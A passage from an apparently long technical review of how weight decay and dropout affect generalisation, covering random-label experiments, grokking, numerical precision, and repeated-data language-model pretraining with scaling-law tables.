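Weight decay alone raised ImageNet test accuracy by 7.4 points and lowered training accuracy by 8.9, as expected from an ordinary regulariser. D'Angelo and colleagues cite the same experiments for an improvement of only 1–2% from weight decay on ImageNet, which does not match these figures. The networks without augmentation reached their best test accuracy partway through training and then got worse. Early stopping could have recovered several points, though probably somewhat less than the table suggests, because the best stopping point was chosen using the test data.

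### What the random labels rule out

Any explanation of the small gap on true labels based only on the architecture and the training procedure would have to hold for random labels too. The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues has the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the narrower claim that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak.

These results do not show that learning theory is wrong or that regularisers do nothing. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a simple class of models is necessary to guarantee good generalisation on every data source. A complex class can still do well on particular sources. They also relay Mikhail Belkin's remark that the random-label results leave room for bounds that use the data, such as bounds based on how clearly the network separates the classes.

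A regulariser can also work by favouring some solutions over others, without making memorisation impossible. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls such preferences soft inductive biases and reproduces harmless interpolation with simple linear models. A penalty on large weights could let a network memorise random labels and still steer it towards a better solution when the labels are real. The experiments with random labels cannot detect this, because on random labels no solution is better than any other.

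A preference for small weights does not fully explain generalisation either. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to handwritten digits using fixed image features, and chose the exact fit with the smallest weights. Its test error was 1.2% without regularisation. Better features halved the error, but the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390. Comparing these lengths is a little unfair because they come from different feature spaces. Even so, Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model, measured by its norm or otherwise, to good generalisation.

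All of these experiments measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence about overfitting in the sense of a rising test *loss*. Nakkiran and colleagues found that test loss can get much worse while accuracy hardly changes.

### The same penalised loss, different test errors

In D'Angelo and colleagues' experiment with different numbers of passes over the data, weight decay lowered test error on the small subsets even though the network still reached zero training error on them. It also helped slightly with a single pass, where there was no generalisation gap to reduce.

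Their main evidence comes from ResNet18, a residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with plain SGD, for which weight decay is the same as an L2 penalty. Runs began with either a large or a small learning rate, which the team cut to 0.001 after 250 passes. Runs with the same decay coefficient then converged to the same training loss and weight norm, and so to the same value of the penalised objective, but those that had begun with a large learning rate had the lowest test errors.

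This comparison matches both the training loss and the norm of the weights. It shows that the penalised loss and the size of the final weights do not fully determine how well the network generalises, because the path training took to reach those weights also matters.

A grid of shorter runs on CIFAR-10, lasting 100 passes, shows how the two settings interact:

| Decay coefficient (test error of the averaged weights) | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
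|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 21% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 11% | 9% |

Raising the learning rate without decay removed most of the error. Decay helped a lot at the middle rate, a little at the highest and not at all at the lowest. Two settings with the same product of learning rate and decay, 0.01 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 0.001, both gave 11% error.

However, the lowest learning rate is a weak test of the penalty. If the batches held 128 images, 100 passes would be about 39,000 steps. A decay coefficient of 0.01 would then shrink a weight that gets no gradient by only about a third over the whole run, so the penalty had little time to take effect.

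The grid may also explain why weight decay did so little for the small Inception network on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate by 5% after every pass, so it fell to a tenth of its initial value within 45 passes. This left weight decay little time to work while the rate was high.

### A conjecture about noise

To explain these results, D'Angelo and colleagues look at the noise in the gradients. Take a classifier with two classes. Let $z_i$ be the network's score for example $i$, $p_i$ the probability it derives from that score, and $y_i$ the label, 0 or 1. The gradient of the loss on that example is

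$$(p_i-y_i)\,\nabla z_i .$$

Once the network fits all the data, training can lower the cross-entropy further by enlarging the weights, which pushes every $p_i$ closer to its label. The factor $p_i-y_i$ then goes to zero, and so does the gradient noise. If the probability of the right answer rises from 90% to 99.9%, the factor shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 and the variance of the noise falls by a factor of 10,000. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights, so with a large learning rate the training loss settles above zero and the noise persists.

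Persistent noise could favour some solutions over others. It makes the weights jitter, and jitter does more damage where the network's outputs are sensitive to the weights, so training should drift towards less sensitive settings. The team conjectures that, on average, SGD behaves as if it were minimising

$$L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\eta\,\sigma^2\,\lVert J(w)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert J(w)\rVert^2$ is the average of $\lVert\nabla z_i\rVert^2$ over the training examples and $\sigma$ is the typical size of $p_i-y_i$. The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. Decay affects the last term indirectly, by keeping $\sigma$ from vanishing.

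They offer no proof, but part of the evidence fits. For weights averaged over training, a larger product of learning rate and weight decay went with a smaller Jacobian. Test error fell and then rose as the product increased, which is what we would expect if this hidden penalty could become too strong.

However, when the team lowered the learning rate at the end of training instead of averaging the weights, a larger initial learning rate gave a larger Jacobian. They suggest that lowering the learning rate changes the noise and therefore the solution. But the runs with equal penalised loss also ended with a lowered learning rate, so the conjecture does not yet explain the team's best evidence.

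Decay also changes training without minibatch noise. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using the gradient of the full set at every step. The curvature of the loss in its steepest direction usually grows in such training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, the point at which gradient descent on a parabola becomes unstable, and then hovers there. Decay slowed this growth. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.02, the curvature would be expected to settle near 100, but it settled near 80 in a fully connected network with a decay coefficient of 0.02. The extra decay did not harm the test loss.

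*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) instead links the benefit of decay to the rank of the weight matrices. Stronger decay removed more of the weak directions in each matrix and kept the strong ones. Losing the weak directions would limit what a layer can store, which is closer to the classical idea of a regulariser. The evidence shows that low rank and decay are correlated, but it does not separate the effect of decay on rank from its effect on step sizes.

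### "Never useful as an explicit regularizer"

D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay had no regularising effect on language models that see their data about once. They trained a model with 124 million weights on web text for 50,000 steps, and the generalisation gap was close to zero with or without decay. Decay coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3 still gave a lower final training loss than no decay. When they removed decay and chose a learning-rate schedule that reproduced the same effective learning rate, the whole loss curve matched the one with decay.

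The match held only at full numerical precision. In bfloat16, a format that stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time, the matched runs diverged. In a separate test with longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, every bfloat16 run without weight decay diverged, and adding decay prevented this.

The team argued from both kinds of training that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps by changing the training dynamics. The single-pass results support this well, since there was no generalisation gap for a regulariser to close. The support is weaker for repeated data, where runs with the same penalised loss had different test errors. Those runs show that the penalty is not the whole explanation, but they don't rule out that it contributes. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, with "seldom" in place of "never".

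### Grokking

Small arithmetic tasks allow a sharper test because weight decay can make the difference between complete failure and complete success on them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They represented each number as an abstract symbol and used half of the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after almost a million. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

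The loss on held-out examples rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then fell. By the definition used here, the network was overfitting throughout that period, and more training reversed the overfitting. Early stopping would have ended the run long before the network learned to divide.

Weight decay was the most effective remedy. On a task about combining permutations, with a limit of 100,000 steps, networks trained with it needed less than half as much training data as those trained with most alternatives, including dropout at a rate of 0.1. Decay towards the network's random starting weights worked nearly as well as decay towards zero. Power and colleagues took this to mean that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

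Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, still explain the benefit of weight decay by the size of the weights. Training loss is low for every weight norm above some value, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits the training data immediately but generalises only when decay has brought the norm down. Guided by this account, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

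The timing fits a slow process of this kind. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports how long networks trained on addition and multiplication together took to reach 90% test accuracy on addition. The learning rate was 0.001 throughout:

| Decay coefficient | Steps to grokking | Learning rate × coefficient × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
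| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| 0 | never | – |

For weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, the waiting time is almost inversely proportional to the decay. A total of 8 or more in the last column means that decay would have reduced a weight with no gradient to less than a thousandth of its size. Grokking thus seems to happen only after decay has removed whatever is not maintained by gradients from the training data.

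Too much weight decay prevents grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports experiments with a very small network on addition modulo 10. Without decay, 20% of the runs grokked, compared with 27% at a coefficient of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0.

The right amount of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found the best coefficient to be 0.001 for a fully connected network with SGD and 5 for a transformer with AdamW, a 5,000-fold difference. Part of this difference comes from the learning rates, since the shrinkage per step (the learning rate times the coefficient) differs by a factor of only about 170. The architecture also changed, so the rest cannot be attributed to AdamW alone.

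### Grokking without decay

Grokking can occur without weight decay. In the best-known example, the division run described above, Power and colleagues used Adam without decay. But other groups often see no grokking without it. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every run with a decay coefficient between 0.0001 and 0.003 grokked, and none of the five runs without decay did so within 15,000 passes.

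Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced many of these failures to rounding errors. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can most easily reduce the cross-entropy by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't change its predictions. The softmax adds up the exponentials of these scores, but standard 32-bit numbers hold only about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. When the score of the right answer leads the others by roughly 20, the computed loss is exactly zero, the gradient for the right answer disappears, and useful learning stops.

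They tested this explanation in two ways, both without weight decay. In one set of runs they replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. The networks then grokked, although the weight norm *increased* substantially. In the other set they kept the softmax and removed from each gradient the part that points along the current weights:

$$g_\perp=g-\frac{w^\top g}{w^\top w}\,w .$$

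The optimiser could no longer lower the loss just by scaling up the weights. With this change to SGD, test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% within 400 steps, without a long phase of overfitting first.

Grokking therefore does not require a shrinking weight norm, which counts against the account in *Omnigrok* as a general explanation. Prieto and colleagues think decay usually works because it pulls the weights in the opposite direction to scaling. They see this as consistent with the view of D'Angelo and colleagues that decay matters for the training dynamics and for numerical precision.

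The agreement is only partial. Prieto and colleagues used the full training set at every step in all their runs, so there was no minibatch noise for decay to sustain, and decay still led to generalisation. A penalty can also do this without noise in theory. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) study full-batch gradient descent on a squared loss with an L2 penalty. They derive conditions under which the network first fits the data and later loses its remaining oscillations between the training points, provided that training stays near the minimum for long enough. Their bounds do not predict when a particular network will grok.

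Decay can also be called an explicit regulariser here, because an L2 penalty changes the objective itself. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up its scores, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. Adding the penalty creates one. For SGD on these tasks, it is therefore too strong to say that decay "never" acts as an explicit regulariser, and "seldom" is easier to defend.

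Weight decay may also matter after grokking. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) kept training a fully connected network without decay well after it had generalised, and its test accuracy eventually collapsed. In an otherwise identical run with a decay coefficient of 0.01, test accuracy stayed at its peak.

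## Language models: single-pass and repeated data

A language model that sees each piece of text once has almost no generalisation gap, so weight decay and dropout have little overfitting to prevent. In this setting, dropout makes results worse, and engineers keep weight decay for other reasons. When text is scarce and the model has to train on it many times, weight decay up to 32 times stronger than usual lowers the test loss considerably, and dropout can also help.

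### Dropout in a single pass

Developers of language models have gradually given up dropout. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all from 2018 and 2019, used a rate of 0.1, while the 2023 report on Meta's LLaMA models does not mention dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu and colleagues tested whether this was the right choice. They trained BERT, which fills in masked words, on 10 billion tokens of web text, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token, on a large mixed text collection. They compared models trained without dropout to models trained at rates of up to 0.3.

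The models without dropout had lower loss on held-out text. Without dropout, Pythia was also better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage after fine-tuning. BERT improved only marginally on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Higher dropout rates did more harm. The team still used dropout while fine-tuning BERT, because fine-tuning goes over a small data set more than once.

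This result makes sense because dropout adds a penalty to the training objective. Without dropout, single-pass training minimises the expected loss on new examples, so adding dropout makes it minimise the wrong quantity, with noisier gradients. On repeated data, the penalty can reduce overfitting enough to offset these disadvantages.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change individual facts in the trained BERT models. One gradient-based editing method succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, while another method worked equally well with or without dropout. The researchers suspect that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, but did not test this directly.

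### Why weight decay stays

The same objection applies to an L2 penalty, but language models are nearly always trained with weight decay, typically with a coefficient of 0.1. D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay lowers the final training loss by changing the step sizes, and that it prevents divergence at low numerical precision.

The best weight decay coefficient depends on how long training lasts. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio, validation loss was lowest at coefficients between 0.5 and 1.0. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0. Values below 0.1 made little difference to the loss, while a value of 10 could make it much worse.

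### Decay and later fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on further data before using it, so the setting that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not give the best final model. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 12 tasks: six in step-by-step reasoning, five in language understanding and common sense, and one in safety. They call a model's ability to learn new tasks its plasticity.

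Stronger weight decay during pretraining improved plasticity. On the reasoning tasks, the best coefficient was 1.0 for all four groups of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for the group trained on 140 tokens per parameter. In that last group, coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, but after fine-tuning, both models with stronger decay clearly beat the one with 0.1.

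Decay may help because it leaves smaller weights, which the same fine-tuning learning rate then changes by a larger proportion. Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and decay used in fine-tuning for one group of models, and the advantage persisted. Each group contained at most ten models, too few to estimate precisely how pretraining loss relates to final performance, but a few clear reversals are enough to show that the lowest pretraining loss does not guarantee the best fine-tuned model.

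It is still uncertain why stronger weight decay improves fine-tuning. With stronger decay, a linear classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the model's internal activations. The matrices that determine which words attend to which also had a lower rank, which was roughly halved when the coefficient was 1.0 instead of the usual value. The experiments do not show that either change causes the improvement.

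Han and colleagues also compared the finished model's loss on its training text with its loss on held-out text. The gap shrank steadily as decay increased, so even after a single pass the model fits its training text more closely than other text, and decay reduces this difference. However, a smaller gap did not always mean a better model. For the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the validation loss was lowest at a decay coefficient of 0.6, and stronger decay narrowed the gap further but raised the validation loss.

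Fine-tuning data come from a different source than pretraining data, so plasticity is separate from generalisation to new text of the same kind.

### Too many passes or too many parameters

Single-pass training requires enough text to avoid repetition. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues write that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by about 3%. They therefore asked how low the loss can go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text.

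With the usual weight decay of 0.1, using more computation eventually made results worse, whether it went into more passes over the data or a larger model. A model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many passes, and its validation loss rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size.

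The team then tuned decay as well:

| Parameters | Best number of passes, decay 0.1 | Best number of passes, tuned decay | Best decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

With tuned decay, each model could make twice as many passes, and the loss fell steadily with size. It followed

$$L=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

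where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 3.47 for the largest model and approaches 3.43 for an infinitely large one. The best loss with standard decay was 3.75. That figure is not a limit of the same kind, because with standard decay the loss stops falling and turns upwards, but most of the improvement does not depend on extrapolation. The largest regularised model already did as well as the standard recipe would with about 2.1 times as much text.

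Theory had predicted this pattern for linear regression. Without regularisation, test loss can rise and then fall again as the model grows, but with an optimally tuned penalty it only falls.

Kim and colleagues reduced the loss further by averaging the outputs of several models of 300 million parameters, each trained separately with different random starting weights and a different data order. Averaging three models gave a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated limit for infinitely many models of infinite size was 3.17. The standard recipe would need about five times as much text to reach that loss.

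Dropout was originally meant to approximate such averaging with less compute. For members of a large ensemble, the team used half as much weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as for a single model. Each member can overfit slightly, because averaging cancels part of the error. A single model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

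### A price for repetition

Kim and colleagues had to search for good settings at every model size. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead looked for a formula that predicts how much harm repetition does. They took the Chinchilla law, a 2022 formula for training on fresh text, and added one term:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}}+P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

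$N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of passes. $E$ is a lower bound on the loss. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as training gets longer, with repeated tokens counted as new. The last term is the loss added by repetition. It equals a fitted constant $P$ times the number of repeats times the number of parameters per unique token, so it is zero in single-pass training.

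The team fitted the formula to hundreds of models with up to about a billion parameters, trained with AdamW for up to 16 passes over the data. An earlier law, in which repeated tokens gradually lose value but never do harm, explained 58% of the variation among the runs with repeated data. The new term, which has one constant, explained 95%.

For example, take a model with 250 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, or 2.5 parameters per token. $P$ is 0.02305 at a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 0.00707 at 1.0, a cut of about 70%. After eight passes, the text has been repeated seven times, so the penalty is $0.02305\times7\times2.5=0.40$ with standard decay and 0.12 with strong decay. Putting the team's other fitted constants into the formula gives these predictions:

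| Training text | Penalty, decay 0.1 | Penalty, decay 1.0 | Predicted loss, decay 0.1 | Predicted loss, decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens, 1 pass | 0 | 0 | 4.39 | 4.38 |
| 100 million tokens, 4 passes | 0.17 | 0.05 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| 100 million tokens, 8 passes | 0.40 | 0.12 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| 100 million tokens, 16 passes | 0.86 | 0.27 | 3.94 | 3.42 |
| 5 billion tokens, 1 pass | 0 | 0 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

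With standard decay, the loss is lowest after about 6 passes and then rises, while with strong decay it keeps falling until about 13. But when there is plenty of fresh text, the loss is 0.14 higher with strong decay (last row).

This simple form exaggerates the harm from moderate repetition. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a version with four constants, which explains over 99% of the variation among the same runs. In this version, the harm grows as the number of repeats raised to the power of about 1.7. With standard decay, the penalty after eight passes is 0.24 instead of 0.40, but the penalty after 16 is nearly unchanged. The best number of passes becomes about 7 with standard decay and 9 or 10 with strong decay, so the advantage of strong decay is smaller than the table suggests, though still clear.

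Standard decay may have so little effect here because the runs are short. With the team's learning rate and batch size, 16 passes over 100 million tokens take about 24,000 steps. Over those steps, a coefficient of 0.1 would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by 24%, while a coefficient of 1.0 would shrink it by 93%.

### The worth of a repeated token

Another way to measure the cost of repetition is to ask how much fresh text would have given the same result. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with the same number of parameters on repeated text and on fresh text. If $U_{\text{eq}}$ is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss as $R$ passes over $U$ tokens, the average worth of a repeated token is

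$$\frac{U_{\text{eq}}-U}{(R-1)\,U}.$$

A worth of 1 means that repeats are as good as new text, and 0 means that they add nothing.

At every training length tested, the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text, and later passes were worth less. When a model with a billion parameters made four passes over a billion tokens, each repeated token was worth 0.59 of a fresh one on average, so the three repeats replaced about 1.8 billion fresh tokens. This average fell to one half after four or five passes in short runs and after about ten in the longest, which used 300 tokens per parameter.

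Chai and Xiong trained most of the weights with Muon and used a different text collection, but their results support the repetition term of Lovelace and colleagues. Repeated text gave a higher loss than the same amount of fresh text, and the difference was nearly proportional to the number of repeats times the number of parameters per unique token. The number of parameters per unique token also explains why studies disagree on whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When the text is fixed, a larger model has more parameters per token, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. If the text grows in proportion to the model, the best number barely changes.

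The loss depends on the order of the text and on regularisation, as well as on the number of passes. Repeating one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a measure that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens). Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so their values would probably change with stronger weight decay. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the earlier law to their own runs, the constant that sets how slowly repeats lose their value rose from 7.8 at a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 to 14.0 at 1.0.

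### When strong decay costs more than it saves

Lovelace and colleagues tried four decay coefficients. Stronger decay made repetition cheaper but raised the floor of the loss:

| Decay coefficient | Price of repetition, $P$ | Fitted floor, $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

By comparison, switching to a more heavily filtered text collection changed $P$ by only 5%.

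Strong decay is therefore a bad choice when text is plentiful or when there is too little computation for many passes. With 250 million unique tokens, a coefficient of 1.0 was predicted to overtake 0.1 at about $3.2\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, roughly what six passes take with 350 million parameters. With more text, the switch comes later. Lovelace and colleagues tested these predictions on new runs, using the model size and number of passes that their formula favoured for each coefficient:

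| Unique tokens | Operations | Perplexity, decay 0.1 | Perplexity, decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | $3\times10^{18}$ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | $1\times10^{19}$ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | $1\times10^{19}$ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | $3\times10^{19}$ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The two settings performed about equally well near the predicted switching points, and strong decay performed much better with three times as much computation. A coefficient of 3.0 helped only when text was very scarce. With 400 million unique tokens, it was never the best choice within the range studied.

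Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay always hurts single-pass training, but Han and colleagues found the lowest single-pass loss at coefficients of 0.5 to 1.0 for 20 tokens per parameter. However, the same coefficient can shrink the weights by different amounts, depending on the learning rate and the number of steps. Lovelace and colleagues used one learning rate for all their models, so better tuning might remove part of the harm they found.

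Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, criticise the use of fixed settings for another reason. If decay stays the same at every scale, the best achievable loss eventually rises as computation increases. They searched for the best decay and learning rate at 110 combinations of text, model size and number of passes, training with Muon. The best decay coefficient followed

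$$\lambda^*\propto U^{-0.87}\,N^{0.40}\,R^{0.66}.$$

Doubling the number of parameters raises the best weight decay by about 32%. Doubling the number of passes over the data raises it by 58%, but doubling the amount of unique text lowers it by 45%. The last two changes both double the number of training steps, so the direction of the effect depends on whether the extra tokens are new. This suggests that weight decay is counteracting overfitting here.

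On 100 million tokens, the recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at $10^{19}$ operations. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same computation and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. It kept improving because it used part of the extra computation for ensembles, which do not overfit more as members are added.

### Slowrun

Baron and colleagues based their set-up on Slowrun, a public competition run by the AI laboratory Q Labs. Participants train a language model on 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest validation loss. Most such competitions reward speed, which rules out methods that need many passes over the data.

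The first baseline from Q Labs (2026), a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a loss of 3.402 when trained with Muon, a decay coefficient of 1.6 and a dropout rate of 0.1. Without heavy decay, this model had done worse than one with 1.4 billion parameters. Adding dropout to heavy decay improved the result further, so decay alone had not removed all the overfitting that dropout can reduce. This is the opposite of the single-pass result, but the model had an extreme ratio of 27 parameters per unique token, while single-pass models usually have about one parameter per 20 tokens.

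*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) later built on the same combination. It trained eight models with 1.8 billion parameters for 32 passes each, with a decay coefficient of 1.3 and dropout of 0.1, and averaged their predictions. The loss was 3.048, about the same as that of a model trained with nanochat, a small open-source training program, on ten times as much text. Regularisation explains only part of this gain, since *q0* also changed the models' architecture and objective in several ways.

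Their new method, q0, saves many models along a few long training runs, uses each saved model as a teacher for the next, and averages the saved models at the end. This lowered the loss to 3.003 with the same 256 passes in total, and to 2.987 with 960. In each short training cycle, the decay coefficient rises as the learning rate falls, to pull the weights towards small values just before the model is saved. Apte's rule for nearly unlimited text does the opposite because it is designed to reach the minimum of the training loss, and a model that sees the same text hundreds of times would overfit there.

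### Batch size and data order

Gradient noise from small batches may provide part of the benefit of weight decay. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) tuned the batch size together with the learning rate, decay and number of passes, using AdamW and a billion unique tokens. For all three model sizes, the loss was lowest with batches of about 64 sequences, whereas comparable models usually use at least 512. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller batch lowered the validation loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20.

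Later in training, the model with the larger batch had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss, so it was overfitting rather than underfitting. Min attributes this to weaker gradient noise, since that noise normally acts as an implicit regulariser. A batch of 16 sequences also gave a lower training loss and a higher validation loss than a batch of 64. Smaller batches mean more steps per pass, so training can fit the data more closely, and below 64 sequences this outweighed the benefit of the extra noise.

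The best weight decay depended on the batch size. With batches of 512 sequences, tuning the decay mattered a lot. With batches of 64, the coefficient chosen after the first pass, 0.3, remained the best until the loss stopped improving. Kim and colleagues needed a much larger coefficient, 3.2, although their largest models also had far more parameters per unique token. Small batches seem to provide some of the regularisation that would otherwise have to come from decay.

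Presenting the same documents differently on each pass also helped. Pretraining usually packs documents end to end into sequences of fixed length, and these sequences can be rebuilt every time:

| Method, 1.5-billion-parameter model (validation loss) | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences in the same order | 3.011 | 3.205 |
| Same sequences in a new order | 2.977 | 3.124 |
| Documents repacked into new sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 |
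| Repacked, with shared and decayed embeddings | 2.946 | 3.030 |

Slowrun participants saw a similar effect when they shuffled the data on every pass, which lowered the baseline's loss from 3.402 to 3.376. The model in the last row of the table uses one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them. This matrix is trained with weight decay, although many recipes exempt it. Sharing the matrix without decay brought almost no benefit, so most of the improvement came from decay.

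Adding all these measures moved the best batch size for the two smaller models from 64 to 128, as expected if the measures replace some of the regularisation from noise. Small batches slow training, however, because the steps must run one after another. Min roughly extrapolates that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion unique tokens to near its best loss would take more than 20 years. With a short deadline, larger batches gave better results despite their weaker regularisation.

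### Does decay act as an explicit regulariser here?

The repeated-data results refute the claim that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" if the claim means that decay does not reduce overfitting. Strong decay raised the loss when text was plentiful and lowered it when the text was repeated many times, as one would expect from a regulariser. If strong decay only improved optimisation, it should also have helped with fresh text. Tuning the learning rate was not a substitute for strong decay, because the models with standard decay still overfitted after Kim and colleagues had tuned it.

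The narrower claim that decay does not help by penalising large weights could still be right. AdamW and Muon apply decay outside the objective, where it also changes the step sizes. When Lovelace and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0 without changing the learning rate, they also made the weights in normalised layers rotate up to about three times as fast per step. Larger steps add noise, and both can favour different solutions. Min showed experimentally that noise alone can delay overfitting, and D'Angelo and colleagues had proposed that decay works partly by maintaining this noise.

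The tuning results of Baron and colleagues provide some evidence that small weights matter in themselves. In a normalised layer, the product of learning rate and weight decay sets how fast the layer turns, and their ratio sets how large its weights become. When the number of passes doubles, the best product rises by only about 9%, but the best ratio falls by more than half. The layers should therefore turn at almost the same speed as before, with weights about a third smaller. If only the speed mattered, there would be no reason to make the weights smaller. However, the best learning rate also falls, which could help separately by slowing down the parts of the network that have no normalisation.

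Decaying the shared embedding matrix may have improved Min's results by shrinking the matrix, which could limit overconfidence directly, or by changing how fast the matrix learns.

Kosson and colleagues' method of training with weight vectors held at a fixed length could separate the two explanations if someone tried it on 100 or 200 million tokens. The angle per step would be set to match what heavy decay produces. If the model still resisted overfitting after many passes, the benefit would come from the steps. If it overfitted as badly as a model with standard decay, the small weights would be responsible.

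## Whether optimisers with the same training loss generalise differently

The experiments on repeated text mostly varied the regularisation, not the optimiser. The reverse test keeps the training objective fixed and changes the optimiser. If two optimisers reach the same training loss but perform differently on new data, the optimiser affects generalisation directly, not only by fitting faster. The two-weight example showed that this can happen, but the effect is harder to find in real networks. Better tuning removed SGD's best-known advantage over Adam on new examples from the same source as the training data, and the clearest recent differences appear on data from other sources.

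### A convex objective with weight decay

A convex training loss can have many minima, as in the two-weight example, but an L2 penalty leaves only one. The penalised objective $J$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so any weights $w$ satisfy

$$\lVert w-w^*\rVert\le\frac{\lVert\nabla J(w)\rVert}{\lambda},$$

where $w^*$ is the minimum. An optimiser that has brought the gradient close to zero must therefore be close to $w^*$, whatever route it took. With $\lambda=0.001$ and a gradient of size 0.00001, it is at most 0.01 away. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, used this to prove that Adam and gradient descent end up with nearly the same test error on such problems.

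The result holds for any positive penalty, but a very small one can take a long time to have an effect. At $\lambda=0.000001$, the gradient has to be a thousand times smaller to give the same guarantee. The proof also requires the penalty to be part of the objective, so it does not cover AdamW, which applies its decay outside the objective. In the two-weight example, AdamW and SGD with decay ended at different weights.

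### A network that can learn the noise

The training objective of a neural network is not convex, and adding a regularisation penalty does not guarantee a single minimum, so different optimisers can reach different solutions. Zou and colleagues constructed a case in which Adam and gradient descent fit the training set equally well but perform very differently on new data.

Each artificial image has two patches. One contains the feature, a single entry that is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class. The other contains noise in a few randomly chosen positions, plus a faint copy of the feature with the opposite sign. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same weights to both patches.

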